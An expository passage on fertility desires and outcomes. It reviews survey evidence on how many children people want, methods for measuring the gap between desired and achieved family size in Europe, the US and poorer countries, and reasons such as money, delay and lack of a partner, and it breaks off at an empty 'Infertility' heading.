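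Pew Research Center's *The Experiences of U.S. Adults Who Don’t Have Children* (2024) supports this. The share of childless adults under 50 who thought they were unlikely ever to have children rose from 37 per cent in 2018 to 47 per cent in 2023. Axios' *Why more U.S. adults are choosing not to have kids* (2024) reports the reasons this group gave. Fifty-seven per cent said they just didn't want to (64 per cent of women and 50 per cent of men), 36 per cent said they could not afford it, and 13 per cent mentioned infertility or another medical reason. If 57 per cent of the 47 per cent did not want children, they made up about 27 per cent of all childless adults under 50, close to the Neals' estimate.

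In two US polls, just over a fifth of all adults wanted no children. Verasight's *Roughly a quarter of Americans say they're childfree by choice* (2026) reports 23 per cent of 1,000 people, and The Conversation's *More than 1 in 5 US adults don't want children* reports almost 22 per cent of 1,500 adults in Michigan. The phrase "by choice" is too strong for the Verasight figure, because the firm counted anyone who had never raised children and did not want any in the future. That would include a woman of 70 who had longed for a baby at 35. When Pew asked childless adults aged 50 and over why they had no children, the most common answer was that it just never happened.

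Most childfree adults in the Michigan survey said they had decided early in life not to have children, according to *Prevalence, age of decision, and interpersonal warmth judgements of childfree adults*. That suggests a settled preference, but this group excludes people who made the same decision early and had become parents by the time of the survey.

### How much the answers change

Ray and colleagues (2018), cited by Broussard, found that almost a third of American women changed their ideal family size within three years. Fallesen and colleagues cite the same study among those showing that ideals are stable or fall slightly with age. Both findings can be true because some women raise their ideal while others lower it, so the average hardly moves. In the Pew analysis, American women who were 20 to 24 in 2002 planned to have 2.4 children on average, and women of the same generation planned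 2.5 ten years later, though they went on to have fewer than that. Some of the individual changes may also be noise, since a woman who would be equally happy with two or three children may name either on a given day.

People also adjust their answers to fit the families they have. Broussard cites a German study by Kuhnt and colleagues (2017), who found that people's ideals rise as they have more children. Parents may find it hard to tell an interviewer that their ideal family would not include their youngest. In Finland, the average ideal of parents did not fall below two, partly because many of them already had two. Interviewers for the Demographic and Health Surveys, which cover mostly poorer countries, try to avoid this problem by asking parents to imagine going back to a time before they had children, but few people can do that.

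Kuhnt and colleagues' result may also reflect parents raising their ideal because they have come to love a child they had not especially wanted. This explanation matters more for the evolutionary question, because the indirect-motive account would predict such a rise. But parents who raise their ideal to justify the family they already have would give the same answer, so the answers alone can't show which explanation is right.

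Childless people often revise in the other direction. Singh followed childless Germans born in 1981–83 and 1991–93 through up to 14 yearly surveys. Interviewers asked them how old they realistically expected to be when they had their first child. Hardly any young adults expected to be over 35. People named later ages, or gave up on having children, when their earlier plans had not worked out, and whether they had a partner strongly affected their answers. Men in particular favoured round numbers, which suggests that many had no definite age in mind before the interviewer asked.

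In *Do People Have Reproductive Goals?* (2019), Máire Ní Bhrolcháin and Éva Beaujouan argue that many people form a preference about how many children to have only when a decision or an interviewer requires one, and discover what they want as their lives unfold. On this view, a young woman who says "two" is giving the most familiar answer to a question she has not yet needed to settle, rather than reporting a goal.

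An experiment gives some support to the idea that people are not firmly committed to the answer "two". In *Is there a strong two-child norm among U.S. women?*, Behrman, Marshall and Keusch asked 1,785 American women aged 18 to 35 to choose between descriptions of families that differed in number of children, income, working hours, marital status and family policies. The women did not significantly prefer two children to none, one or three, though they did prefer two to four. Being married and having enough money for the bills mattered more to them than whether the family had two children.

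The result is an average, so if some women strongly want children and others strongly want none, their choices can cancel out and the average preference will look weak even if few women are indifferent. Women aged 18 to 25 were more drawn to having no children than the older women were. The experiment is therefore good evidence against a general attachment to having two children, but poor evidence that most young women do not care whether they have a child.

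### Do intentions predict births?

People's stated intentions predict whether they later have a child, so the answers are not just made up on the spot and forgotten. In *Do Fertility Intentions Affect Fertility Behavior?* (1999), Robert Schoen and colleagues followed white Americans in a national survey over several years. Intentions strongly predicted who had a child, even after the researchers accounted for people's backgrounds and circumstances, and only marital status predicted births about as well. Broussard describes intentions as better predictors than ideals or desires.

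Researchers have found that as women approach the end of their fertile years, the total number of children they intend to have comes to match the number they have had. This does not show that early plans are reliable, because a woman of 44 who intends no more children has, by definition, an intended total equal to the number she already has, whatever she planned when she was younger.

Schoen's result does not have this problem, because people stated their intentions before the births. It is also compatible with Ní Bhrolcháin and Beaujouan's argument, because a couple can sincerely decide to have a baby this year without ever having had a lifetime target. Yeatman and Smith-Greenaway note that demographers generally regard asking whether someone wants a child, or another child, as the most reliable and valid measure of fertility desires. This would make sense if people know whether they want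 a next child better than how many they want in all.

### Could two children be an evolved target?

A fixed target of two children could hardly have evolved. Anthony Volk and Jeremy Atkinson estimated in 2013 that nearly half of children in hunter-gatherer and historical societies died before adulthood. Women who stopped at two births would have raised about one child each, and the number of their descendants would have halved every generation. Even people who aimed for two surviving children would have left fewer descendants than people who aimed for three, wherever parents could raise a third.

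The number of children people favour has also changed too fast to be inherited. Gallup found that the share of Americans who favoured three or more children fell from 70 to 52 per cent between 1967 and 1971.

A learned norm explains how many children people say they want better than an evolved response to hardship does. Kaplan, Lancaster and colleagues suggest that people evolved to respond flexibly to conditions, in which case they would want fewer children when times were hard. Greece fits this account. N-IUSSP's *The decline of family size ideals and the Great Recession in Europe* reports that the ideal there fell by roughly 0.2 to 0.4 of a child around the recession that began in 2008. But ideals stayed stable in Italy, which also had a severe recession. In the United States, Gallup attributes the change around 1970 to shifting norms and to fears of overpopulation after *The Population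 Bomb* was published in 1968, neither of which made it harder to feed a child. Golovina, Nitsche and colleagues (2024) concluded in *Birth cohort changes in fertility ideals*, the published version of the Finnish study, that individuals' social and economic circumstances did not explain the growing preference for having no children.

People may still have an evolved wish for a child, while society determines how many they want, much as hunger is innate but eating three meals a day is a custom. If they do, most people in most societies should want at least one child, and the wish should persist when having one becomes difficult, as it seems to among women who have experienced infertility. It should also persist after people stop believing they ought to have children.

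Regret among childless people is a less useful test of whether the desire for children is evolved. Gallup reported in an older article that most older Americans without children wished they had had them, and took this as a sign that an "evolutionary function" was still operating. But people might feel the same regret without an evolved wish if they have spent their lives among neighbours who nearly all think a family should include children.

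American data on wanting at least one child support the idea of an evolved wish for children until about 2012, but are hard to reconcile with it after that. In 2002, decades after most Americans had stopped believing that people ought to have children, 94 per cent of women aged 20 to 24 had a child or planned to have one. That share later fell by more than a quarter in eleven years, while those who still planned children continued to plan more than two. If the wish for children were evolved and society determined only how many children people wanted, the planned number should have changed while the share wanting at least one held steady.

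The Pew figures record intentions, so young women may want children as much as ever but doubt that they will be able to have them. This explains the Finnish figures less well, because that survey asked about people's ideal number of children, and over roughly the same years fewer Finns reported baby fever. But these answers come from people under 35, some of them barely twenty, and Golovina and Nitsche note that their study could not show whether Finns born after 1985 will still prefer to have no children later in life.

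## How far does achieved family size fall short of what people wanted?

Surveys rarely ask people whether they had fewer children than they wanted, so researchers compare the number of children people had with the number they once said they wanted, or now say they would have liked. Because those answers vary with age and question wording, estimates of the shortfall vary too.

Yeatman and Smith-Greenaway recommend separate terms for populations and individuals. The fertility gap is the difference between the average number of children people in a population wanted and the average number they had. A person has unrealised fertility if they had fewer children than they wanted. A population can have a great deal of unrealised fertility and no fertility gap if enough other people had more children than they wanted.

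### Five ways to measure the shortfall

Yeatman and Smith-Greenaway found five methods in the research they reviewed.

| Method | What people wanted | What they had |
|---|---|---|
| Aggregate-period | Average number wanted or intended, from a survey | Total fertility rate at about the same time |
| Aggregate-cohort | Average number wanted or intended by a generation in its early twenties | Average number the same generation had by about 40 |
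| Individual-number | Number each woman says, in her forties, that she would have liked | Number she had |
| Individual-more | Whether a woman in her late forties wants a child, or another child | Not needed |
| Individual-longitudinal | Number each person wanted or intended when young | Number the same person had by the forties |

The aggregate-period method is the easiest because it needs only a survey and the current birth rate. John Bongaarts used it in 2008 for 13 European countries and found that women were having an average of 0.44 fewer children than the ideal. He first adjusted the birth rates for postponement, which would otherwise have exaggerated the gap. The survey and the birth rate also describe different people, because a 20-year-old's answer concerns births over the next twenty years, while this year's birth rate depends mostly on older women who formed their wishes earlier.

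Following one generation avoids this mismatch but takes about twenty years, during which people can change their minds. Suppose a generation of women wants 2.3 children on average at age 22 and 2.0 at 35, and ends up with 1.9. The aggregate-cohort method gives a gap of 0.4, although they had only 0.1 fewer than they wanted at 35.

Asking women in their forties how many children they would have liked can understate the shortfall, because some lower their answer to match the family they have. Others name a number without considering money, health or a partner, which can overstate it. The individual-more method uses the question demographers trust most, whether a woman wants a child or another child. But a woman of 47 may have stopped wanting a baby because she knows she is unlikely to conceive, so this method probably underestimates the shortfall.

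The individual-longitudinal method uses answers people gave before they knew how their lives would turn out, so they cannot have adjusted their answers to fit. But it is hard to decide how to treat people who changed their minds. For example, two women might each want three children at 22 and have one. The first finds that she is happy with one child. The second's marriage ends, she meets nobody else, and by 45 she has persuaded herself that one was the right number. The longitudinal method counts both as having unrealised fertility, while the individual-number method counts neither. Most people would say that only the second woman fell short. Yeatman and Smith-Greenaway think that people revise their wishes for both reasons, so neither early nor late answers are always the right benchmark.

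### What an average hides

An invented example shows how much these methods can differ when applied to the same people. In a group of 100 women aged 45, 14 had one more child than they wanted, 41 had exactly the number they wanted, and 45 had fewer, by 1.2 on average.

- Children wanted but not born: 45 × 1.2 = 54
- Children born beyond the number wanted: 14 × 1 = 14
- Average gap: (54 − 14) ÷ 100 = 0.4 children per woman

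The gap of 0.4 alone does not show that 45 women had fewer children than they wanted and 14 had more. The gap would be the same if 40 of 100 women had one child too few and the other 60 had the number they wanted. If 15 of the original 100 women still want a child at age 45, the individual-more method gives a rate of 15 per cent, a third of the 45 per cent given by the individual-number method.

The average gap can even disappear. If each of the 55 women who did not fall short had one child more than she wanted, the 100 women would have 55 extra children and 54 missing ones. On average they would have slightly more children than they wanted, though 45 of them would still have too few. Feltrin et al. (2026) note that people with too few children and people with too many may coexist in both low- and high-fertility societies.

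### Women born in the early 1970s

*The Gap Between Lifetime Fertility Intentions and Completed Fertility* (Beaujouan and Berghammer, 2019) is the widest comparison of how many children one generation wanted and had, covering 19 European countries and the United States. Most of the women were born between 1970 and 1975 and answered surveys at ages 20 to 24, mainly in the 1990s. The study compares the average number of children they intended to have with the average number that women of the same generation had by about 40.

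The answers are called intentions, but the standard questionnaire asked women whether they wanted children "some time" and, if so, how many, which is closer to a question about desires. The Dutch survey asked how many children women expected and the British one how many they thought they would have, so the figures for those countries may be lower than if the surveys had asked how many children women wanted.

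In all 20 countries, women had fewer children on average than they had said they wanted or expected. Austrian women had wanted 1.95 children but had 1.67, a gap of 0.28. The gap was more than 0.6 in Italy, Greece and Spain, where women had wanted fairly large families but had small ones. It was between 0.3 and 0.4 in the weaker economies of Central and Eastern Europe, particularly the Baltic states, and smaller in the Czech Republic and Hungary. Britain, France and the United States also had fairly small gaps.

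Women can have relatively many children and still have a large gap. Norwegian women born in the late 1960s had 2.08 children on average, about 0.4 more than the Austrian women. Their gap was one of the larger ones in Western Europe because they had wanted 2.46, the highest average that Beaujouan and Berghammer mention.

Many women did not give a definite answer. The share who said they did not know, or whose answer was missing, ranged from 1 per cent in Estonia to 27 per cent in Germany. Beaujouan and Berghammer left out Finland, Canada and New Zealand because the share there was above 30 per cent. If undecided women wanted fewer children than the others, the true gaps are smaller. Counting births only up to about age 40 also makes the gaps slightly too large, since some women have a child later.

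### Childlessness and smaller families

Women can fall short by having no children or by having fewer than they hoped. Beaujouan and Berghammer measured the first as excess childlessness, the share of women who had no children minus the share who had said they wanted none. In Austria, 5.8 per cent of women had wanted no children and 19.9 per cent had none, an excess of 14.1 percentage points.

This excess accounts for the whole Austrian gap. Women who wanted children wanted about 2.07 on average (1.95 ÷ 0.942), and mothers had about 2.08 (1.67 ÷ 0.801). Some mothers will still have had fewer children than they wanted, and the women who became mothers may have wanted larger families than those who did not.

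The same reasoning gives a rough estimate for other countries, if women who wanted children wanted about 2.1 on average.

| Women born mostly in the early 1970s | Gap, children per woman | Excess childlessness | Part of the gap due to it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Austria | 0.28 | 14 points | About 0.3 |
| Spain and Italy | More than 0.6 | About 20 points | About 0.4 |
| Baltic states | 0.3 to 0.4 | Less than 11 points | Less than 0.25 |

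In Spain and Italy, mothers also had fewer children than they had hoped for, which explains perhaps a third of the gap. In the Baltic states, this explains more of the gap because relatively few women had no children.

The direct-desire account predicts that most childlessness is unwanted. Even if every Austrian woman who had wanted no children remained childless, at least 71 per cent of the childless women (14.1 of 19.9) had wanted a child when they were in their early twenties. In Spain and Italy, where about 22 per cent of women had no children, the share is about nine in ten. This assumes that the undecided women ended up childless about as often as the others. The pattern fits the direct-desire account but does not rule out the social-norm account. A woman of 21 who has grown up thinking that everyone has children would also say that she wanted some, and may have stopped wanting them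 by 35.

There is some evidence that norms affect whether women have a first child. In most of Central and Eastern Europe, only about 10 to 12 per cent of women had no children, despite high unemployment in the 1990s. Beaujouan and Berghammer think that disapproval of childlessness mattered more there than the economy or family policy, and that women had one child rather than none. In a 2006 survey, 67 per cent of Bulgarians strongly disapproved of a woman choosing never to have children. Only 8 per cent of Slovenes did, and almost 15 per cent of Slovenian women had no children, more than in the rest of the region. Norway does not fit this pattern, since only 1 per cent of Norwegians strongly disapproved but fewer than 15 per cent of women had no children. Disapproval may therefore lead some women to have a child, but most women can become mothers without it.

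### Differences by education

Beaujouan and Berghammer also compared women by level of education in 11 European countries and the United States, using answers from women aged 25 to 29, most of whom had finished their studies. In most countries, highly educated women had the largest gap between the number of children they wanted and the number they had. They had wanted about as many children as other women and were no more likely to have wanted none, but they had fewer.

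The gap varied widely by country and, in some countries, by education. In Spain and Switzerland, highly educated women had about 0.9 fewer children than they had wanted, compared with 0.3 fewer among the least educated. In Italy the gap was 0.6 to 0.7 at every level of education. In Norway, Germany, Austria and the Czech Republic it was less than 0.3 at every level. In Britain, the least educated women had almost as many children as they had wanted.

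The Swiss figures are imprecise because they come from only 64 women with little education and 97 with a great deal. The gap may also look smaller among less educated women because many of them had already had children by their late twenties, and those children counted towards the number they wanted. A woman of 28 who has two children and wants no more cannot fall short of two, whereas a childless graduate of the same age who wants two still can.

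Unplanned births may also hide shortfalls among less educated women, because a woman who has an unplanned third child offsets, in the average, another who wanted two children and had one. Beaujouan and Berghammer suggest that this helps explain the small gap in the United States. France has a similarly small gap but much more generous family policies, so similar averages can come from quite different circumstances.

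Across the twelve countries, education made a large difference to how many children women had but little difference to how many they wanted. This is evidence that highly educated women had small families for reasons other than a weaker wish for children, at least in this generation.

### Did women miss a goal or change their minds?

Some demographers doubt that such a gap measures frustrated wishes. Steve Smallwood and Julie Jefferies, who found a gap of 0.2 to 0.3 of a child among British women born in the late 1950s, wrote that it "should not necessarily be interpreted as an unmet need for fertility". They thought it could equally reflect uncertain intentions that women adjusted to their circumstances. Christine Bachrach and Philip Morgan, much like Ní Bhrolcháin and Beaujouan, have argued that a young adult asked about family size may only be describing a typical family, not her own plan.

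Ronald Freedman and his colleagues first interviewed a group of young American women in 1962, near the end of the baby boom. The women expected or wanted 3.67 children on average and had 2.67, a gap of one child. The gap was a quarter as large among American women born between 1957 and 1964, even though they had fewer children. The women interviewed in 1962 had their children while Gallup polls showed large families rapidly losing favour, so many of them probably had fewer children because they had come to want fewer.

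The gap can also close because people want fewer children. American women aged 20 to 24 in 2023 planned only 1.5 children on average. If they have that many, demographers will find no gap, even if having children has become no easier.

Whether researchers measure by period or by generation also changes which countries appear to fall furthest short. Tomáš Sobotka and Wolfgang Lutz compared intentions with birth rates adjusted for postponement and found an average gap of 0.34 children across the European Union. The gap was largest in Central and Eastern Europe, at 0.44, and moderate in Southern Europe. Beaujouan and Berghammer instead followed a single generation and found the largest gaps in Southern Europe. The two methods would therefore lead a government to different conclusions about where people most need help to have children.

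### The same people, twenty years apart

To find out how many people fell short, researchers have to follow them over time, as Philip Morgan and Heather Rackin (2010) did using the National Longitudinal Survey of Youth in the United States. According to Yeatman and Smith-Greenaway, 35 per cent of women and 43 per cent of men had fewer children in their forties than they had intended as young adults.

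The average gap among the women was much less striking. They had intended 2.22 children at 24 and had 1.97, a difference of 0.25, or 25 births per 100 women. But 35 in every 100 women fell short, each by at least one child, which makes at least 35 missing births. The other women must therefore together have had at least 10 more births than they had intended. The true number is probably higher, because some of the 35 will have fallen short by two or three.

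Men's higher rate is surprising if women want a child more strongly, as Caplan supposed, but a stronger wish need not mean wanting more children or finding it harder to have them. Some of the 43 per cent may also have gone on to have the children they wanted, since men in their forties can still become fathers. Yeatman and Smith-Greenaway report that the few studies of men find levels of unrealised fertility similar to women's and sometimes higher, but that researchers know little about its causes or consequences for men.

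### Four measures among American women

Broussard compared four measures in the United States. One uses a question that the National Survey of Family Growth last asked in 1995, about how many children a woman would choose to have in her whole life. Of the women who were then 20 to 24, 97 per cent chose at least one child and 89.2 per cent chose two or more. By 2015 to 2019, 83.5 per cent of the same generation had at least one child and 66.8 per cent had two or more. The difference of 22.4 percentage points for two or more children is the highest of her estimates.

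Broussard treats 22.4 per cent as closer to an upper limit than the other measures, because some of these women will have changed their minds since 1995. But in one respect it is too low. It is the difference between two shares, so it misses some women who had fewer children than they wanted. A woman who wanted three children and had two does not affect it, and a woman who wanted one and had two cancels out another who wanted two and had one. Morgan and Rackin's 35 per cent comes from an older generation and is based on intentions instead of ideals, but it suggests how much larger a count of individuals could be.

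The other three measures use the answers reported earlier from women in their forties: wanting a baby (16 per cent), being bothered not to have one (8.1 per cent) and intending to have one (3.5 per cent). The last figure is so low partly because the survey recorded sterile women as intending no more children, without asking them. Almost 40 per cent of the women had been surgically sterilised and another 7 per cent were sterile for other reasons. Among the women who were asked, 6.6 per cent intended to have a baby.

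Interviewers asked sterile women a hypothetical version of the question, whether they would want a baby "if it were possible", and 18.8 per cent said yes, against 13.4 per cent of other women. Broussard suggests that the hypothetical wording may have encouraged a yes, or that some of these women had discovered they were sterile while trying for a baby. A woman who regrets her sterilisation clearly has unrealised fertility, so a measure based on intentions leaves out some of the people it should count.

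Only 30.5 per cent of the women who wanted a baby, or about 4.9 per cent of all the women, said that it would bother them some or a great deal not to have one. Another 3.2 per cent of all the women would be bothered but had not said that they wanted a baby. Some of them may have answered that they did not know, which Broussard counted as a no, and others may have given up wanting a baby but still minded not having one. Even among women who intended to have a baby, fewer than half would be bothered much if they did not.

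The measures also identify different women. Black women had more than twice the odds of white women of intending to have a baby in their forties, but only about half the odds of saying that it would bother them not to. The difference in how bothered they would be shrank once Broussard controlled for the number of children women already had and other aspects of their reproductive history. Black women would therefore seem to need help more than white women if researchers judged need by intentions, but less if they judged it by expected distress.

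Greil and colleagues (2022) asked American women aged 25 to 45 a more open question, whether they would change anything about their past reproductive decisions, and classified 14 per cent as having unfulfilled desires. Their reasons included infertility, miscarriage and having had children at the wrong time, so some of them may have had as many children as they wanted.

| How researchers identified a shortfall among American women | Result |
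|---|---|
| Fewer children in the forties than intended when young (Morgan and Rackin) | 35% |
| Drop from the share who once chose two or more children to the share who had them (Broussard) | 22.4 points |
| Wants a baby or another baby at 40–49 (Broussard) | 16% |
| Would change something about past decisions, with an unfulfilled desire, at 25–45 (Greil and colleagues) | 14% |
| Would be bothered some or a great deal not to have a baby, at 40–49 (Broussard) | 8.1% |
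| Wants a baby and would be bothered, at 40–49 (calculated from Broussard) | About 4.9% |
| Intends to have a baby, at 40–49 (Broussard) | 3.5% |

Women who would not be bothered may still have really wanted a child. Casterline and Han (2017) argue that a wish given up for the sake of another can still be valid, and the loss genuine. For example, a woman who wanted a third child but chose to keep her job may have no regrets. The figures on distress do suggest that most people who fall short don't suffer badly for it. But many of these women already had children, and Yeatman and Smith-Greenaway think that people with no children are likely to find a shortfall harder to bear than people who wanted one more.

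### Shortfalls in poorer countries

Shortfalls are not confined to wealthy societies, though most research on them concerns Europe and the United States. Casterline and Han measured how common they are elsewhere, using the Demographic and Health Surveys from 78 countries in Africa, Asia and Latin America. They looked at women aged 44 to 48, few of whom would have another child. The results depended heavily on how they measured a shortfall. In sub-Saharan Africa, 45 per cent of the women had fewer children than they said they would have liked, but only 18 per cent still wanted a child. In South Asia, the figures were 13 and 2 per cent.

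In some of the sub-Saharan African countries with high rates, women have more children on average than they want. The same happens in the invented example, where the average gap disappears because women with more children than they wanted outnumber those with fewer.

Yeatman and Smith-Greenaway applied the individual-number method to recent surveys of women aged 45 to 49 in 24 countries. In three-quarters of these countries, more than 40 per cent of the women had wanted more children than they had. The rate was almost 60 per cent in Hong Kong, where the total fertility rate is below one, and nearly the same in Gabon, where it is 3.6. Only Nepal had a rate below 10 per cent, and women there both wanted and had about two children. Lower rates have also been found in Africa, such as the 19 per cent for Nigeria in an online survey of people aged 50 to 88 carried out for the United Nations Population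 Fund.

These results make it hard to argue that wealth is the main reason people fall short. A Gabonese woman of 47 is as likely to have missed her goal as a woman in Hong Kong, though probably for different reasons. Women who want five children also have more ways to fall short than women who want two, because they need to stay fertile, healthy and usually partnered for longer. So equal rates do not show that people in the two places face equal obstacles or want children equally strongly.

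Yeatman and Smith-Greenaway counted all the children a woman had ever borne, including those who died, so a woman who wanted four children, gave birth to four and lost one does not count as falling short. The rates of falling short are therefore too low where many children die. Women may also fall short because they want a son or a daughter and keep hoping for one, though Yeatman and Smith-Greenaway cite research on Africa and Asia which found that the number of children mattered more than their sex.

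### How large is the gap?

Women born in the early 1970s in Europe and the United States had, on average, about 0.3 to 0.4 fewer children than they had wanted in their early twenties. They had wanted a little over two, so they ended up with roughly five-sixths of that number. In Southern Europe, apart from Portugal, the gap was closer to twice as large as in Britain or the United States. The gap is unlikely to be only an effect of the method, because it appeared in every country and estimates based on birth rates gave a similar average.

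Even so, the gap explains only part of low fertility. If Austrian women had had all the children they wanted, they would have averaged 1.95, still below the replacement level of about 2.08. Their actual average was 0.41 below replacement, of which 0.28 came from the gap and 0.13 from wanting fewer children than replacement requires.

The range is much wider for individuals. About a third of American women, and more than 40 per cent of women in most of the countries that Yeatman and Smith-Greenaway compared, had fewer children than a number they had given at some point. About one American woman in six still wanted a baby in her forties, and about one in twenty wanted one and expected to mind not having one. The larger figures better measure how often people's lives differ from what they had hoped, while the smaller ones better measure how many people are left with a strong unmet wish.

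Yeatman and Smith-Greenaway propose asking people near the end of their reproductive years, "Do you wish you had had more children?", and then how many more. Researchers would then not have to infer a wish from two unrelated answers. Parents might still be reluctant to say that their family was too small, and childless people might have come to accept having no children, so the answers would probably understate how many had once wanted more. The question would be most useful alongside what the same people had said at 22, because researchers could then separate those who had changed their minds from those who still wished they had had more.

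## Why do people end up with fewer children than they wanted?

Suppose Anna, Beth and Clara each wanted two children at 22 and each have one at 45. Anna tried for years to have a second child and could not conceive. Beth wanted a second but decided against it because she would have had to give up her job. Clara found she liked life with one child and stopped wanting another. The longitudinal method would count all three as having fallen short by one child.

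### Blocked, outweighed and revised wishes

The three women's histories give us different evidence of how strongly each wanted another child. The fact that Anna has only one is almost no evidence, because infertility would have prevented another birth however much she wanted one. How long she kept trying would be better evidence. Beth wanted a second child less than she wanted to keep her job. She may still have wanted one badly if the job was the family's only income, but probably did not if she would only have missed a promotion.

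Clara is the hardest to interpret. At 22 she may have given a conventional answer without much thought, or she may have had a real wish that one child satisfied. She may also have stopped wanting a second child because she could not see how to have one. If Clara had stayed childless and been content, her case would be stronger evidence against an evolved wish for children, because the direct-desire account predicts that people want at least one.

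Yeatman and Smith-Greenaway use Miller's sequence of desires, intentions and births to identify where people fall short of the family size they wanted. In their scheme, competing goals mostly lead people to intend fewer children than they desire, while infertility mostly leads them to have fewer than they intend. Others change their minds and no longer want the children they once did.

| Case | Wants the child | Plans to have it | Has it |
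|---|---|---|---|
| Blocked | Yes | Yes, until the obstacle becomes clear | No |
| Outweighed | Yes | No | No |
| Revised | Not any more | No | No |

Several of these causes often affect the same person. A woman may put off a baby for her career at 31, fail to conceive at 39 and say at 45 that she never wanted children all that much. Broussard gives the example of a woman who wants three children and, after repeated miscarriages, comes to want only two. Sociologists call a wish given up in this way relinquished. In survey answers, it looks like a change of mind, even though the cause was a physical obstacle.

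### The reasons people give

For *The Real Fertility Crisis* (2025), the United Nations Population Fund (UNFPA) asked people why they had had, or expected to have, fewer children than they wanted. The polling firm YouGov surveyed more than 14,000 adults online in 14 countries with over 37 per cent of the world's population. Among adults of reproductive age, 11 per cent expected to have fewer children than they would ideally choose, 7 per cent expected more and 37 per cent expected the number they wanted. The other 45 per cent did not know or would not say. Among people aged 50 and over, 31 per cent had had fewer children than they would have chosen, and 12 per cent had had more.

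Among people who gave an answer, 20 per cent of the younger group expected to have fewer children than they wanted, and 38 per cent of the older group had done so. Older people may have wanted larger families to begin with, but the difference would also arise if most people who fall short do not expect to.

YouGov then asked the roughly 10,000 respondents who had or wanted children what had led them, or was likely to lead them, to have fewer than they initially desired. They could choose as many of 14 reasons as they liked.

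| Reason | All 14 countries | Lowest | Highest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Financial limitations | 39% | 19% (Sweden) | 58% (South Korea) |
| Unemployment or insecure work | 21% | 5% (Sweden) | 33% (Thailand, South Africa) |
| Housing | 19% | 6% (Sweden) | 31% (South Korea) |
| No partner, or no suitable one | 14% | 4% (Indonesia) | 25% (Thailand) |
| Worry about politics, war or pandemics | 14% | 6% (Sweden) | 23% (Thailand) |
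| Partner wanted fewer children | 13% | 8% (Hungary, Mexico) | 19% (India, Nigeria, United States) |
| Change of heart | 13% | 4% (Sweden) | 19% (Indonesia) |
| Infertility or difficulty conceiving | 12% | 6% (Indonesia) | 19% (Thailand) |
| Too little good childcare | 12% | 3% (Sweden) | 28% (South Korea) |
| Partner did too little housework or childcare | 11% | 5% (Hungary, Sweden) | 19% (South Korea) |

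More than half of respondents chose at least one economic reason, and only 13 per cent said they had changed their minds. UNFPA concludes that the real crisis is people's inability to have the families they want. If the answers are accurate, most people who had fewer children than they wanted did so because something prevented them or mattered more to them, and few because their wishes changed.

The answers are weaker evidence than they seem, partly because the question assumes a shortfall. More than half of 10,000 people blamed money, and they make up over a third of the whole sample. That is more than the share of over-50s who had fallen short and about three times the share of younger adults who expected to. Many of those who blamed money must therefore have been naming something that might hold them back, not something that already had. Money is also an easier reason to give than a change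 of mind, especially for parents who may not want to say that one child turned out to be enough.

"Financial limitations" can also mean different things. Yeatman and Smith-Greenaway distinguish people who fear they could not feed and house another child from people who want to spend more on each child they have. Nigerians are far poorer than South Koreans, but 32 per cent of them blamed financial limitations, compared with 58 per cent of South Koreans. The South Koreans were probably thinking of the cost of raising a child to the standard their neighbours expect.

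YouGov also asked what might lead people to have more children than their ideal number, and the most common answer, at 21 per cent, was an improvement in their finances. This is odd if the ideal was a fixed wish, because extra money should help people reach it but give them no reason to exceed it. UNFPA suggests that better finances may make people more open to another child, or may remove an excuse when a partner or relative presses for one. If the first explanation is right, some respondents had already taken their income into account when they named an ideal, and had wanted more children than they said.

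### How delay becomes childlessness

Many people end up with fewer children than they wanted by postponing a child rather than deciding against one. In UNFPA's survey, 23 per cent of respondents had at some time wanted a child but felt unable to have one then. More than 40 per cent of this group, or at least 9 in every 100 respondents, eventually gave up the wish. The others had a child later or were still hoping to.

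Singh's German panel shows individuals delaying their first child. At 23, 383 of 703 childless people realistically expected to have their first child by 28. Five years later, only 152 of the 703 had had a child or were expecting one, so at most 40 per cent of the 383 had met that expectation. Of the 159 people who had named 28 exactly, 26 had a child or were expecting one by then, and 47 had moved their target to 30.

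The age at which childless people aimed to have children tended to rise as they got older. Among women who were childless at both 24 and 29, the most common target age rose from 28 to 32. Among men it rose from 30 to 35, so it was six years away at both ages. Only a sixth to a third of people gave each of these answers, but most of Singh's other comparisons showed the same shift.

As childless people reached their late thirties, a growing share said they did not want a child. This is partly because the people who most want children have them and leave the childless group. But Singh followed the same individuals over time, and many of them went from expecting a child to not wanting one. Yeatman and Smith-Greenaway, drawing partly on Alison Gemmill's research on childless American women, describe how people who repeatedly postpone having children can run out of years in which they could conceive.

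Delay also helps to explain why highly educated women fall further short of the number of children they wanted, a pattern that Ann Berrington and Serena Pattaro (2014) found in Britain too. Natalie Nitsche and Sarah Hayford (2020) studied the generation of Americans that Morgan and Rackin had followed. Among women who had wanted three or more children, those with degrees were less likely to become mothers than those who had not gone to college. Graduates who did become mothers had as many children as other mothers. Women who married after 30 were also less likely to have any children, but those who did had as many as other mothers.

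These results suggest that delay mainly stops people from starting a family and has less effect on family size once they have started. Nitsche and Hayford found similar age patterns among men, whose fertility declines later and more slowly than women's, and took this as a sign that the causes were more social than biological. Amélie Quesnel-Vallée and Philip Morgan (2003) also found that American men fell short of their early goals more often than women did. If a biological deadline were the main obstacle, women should have fallen short more often.

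Broussard's results also suggest that many graduates had delayed having children rather than given up on having them. Among American women in their forties, those with a degree had 4.5 times the odds of still intending to have a baby, compared with those who had not finished high school. This estimate is very imprecise (95 per cent confidence interval 1.3 to 15.6). When Broussard compared women with the same number of births and similar reproductive health, the odds ratio fell to 2.5 and the difference could have been due to chance. So graduates may have been more likely to intend to have a baby mainly because they had fewer children.

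### Partners

Most people want to have children with a partner, but many don't have a suitable one when they are ready. Beaujouan and Berghammer cite research showing that women who separate have fewer children on average than those who don't. In Singh's panel, people who separated were the most likely to raise their target age for having a child, and those who found a partner often lowered it.

The effect was strongest late in the fertile years. Single people aged 35 to 39 who stayed single were especially likely to keep saying that they were unsure about having a child or did not want one. But a relatively large share of those who found a partner switched within a year from these answers to naming an age at which they expected a child. These people seem to have meant that they did not want a child on their own. Researchers who asked them only once, while they were single, would have mistaken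 this for a settled preference. However, few people in the panel went straight from such an answer to a pregnancy, so it is unclear how many of the new plans led to births.

Lacking a partner does not prevent someone from having children as completely as infertility can. In many countries a single woman can conceive with donor sperm or apply to adopt, but most single women who want children do neither. The cost, the law and the work of raising a child alone discourage them. They may also have wanted children only with a partner.

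Couples can also disagree. If a woman wants a third child but respects her husband's refusal to have one, only she ends up with fewer children than she wanted. Birth records would not show her wish for another child. Thirteen per cent of women told UNFPA that a partner who did too little housework or childcare stood in the way of having the children they wanted, compared with 8 per cent of men.

### Infertility

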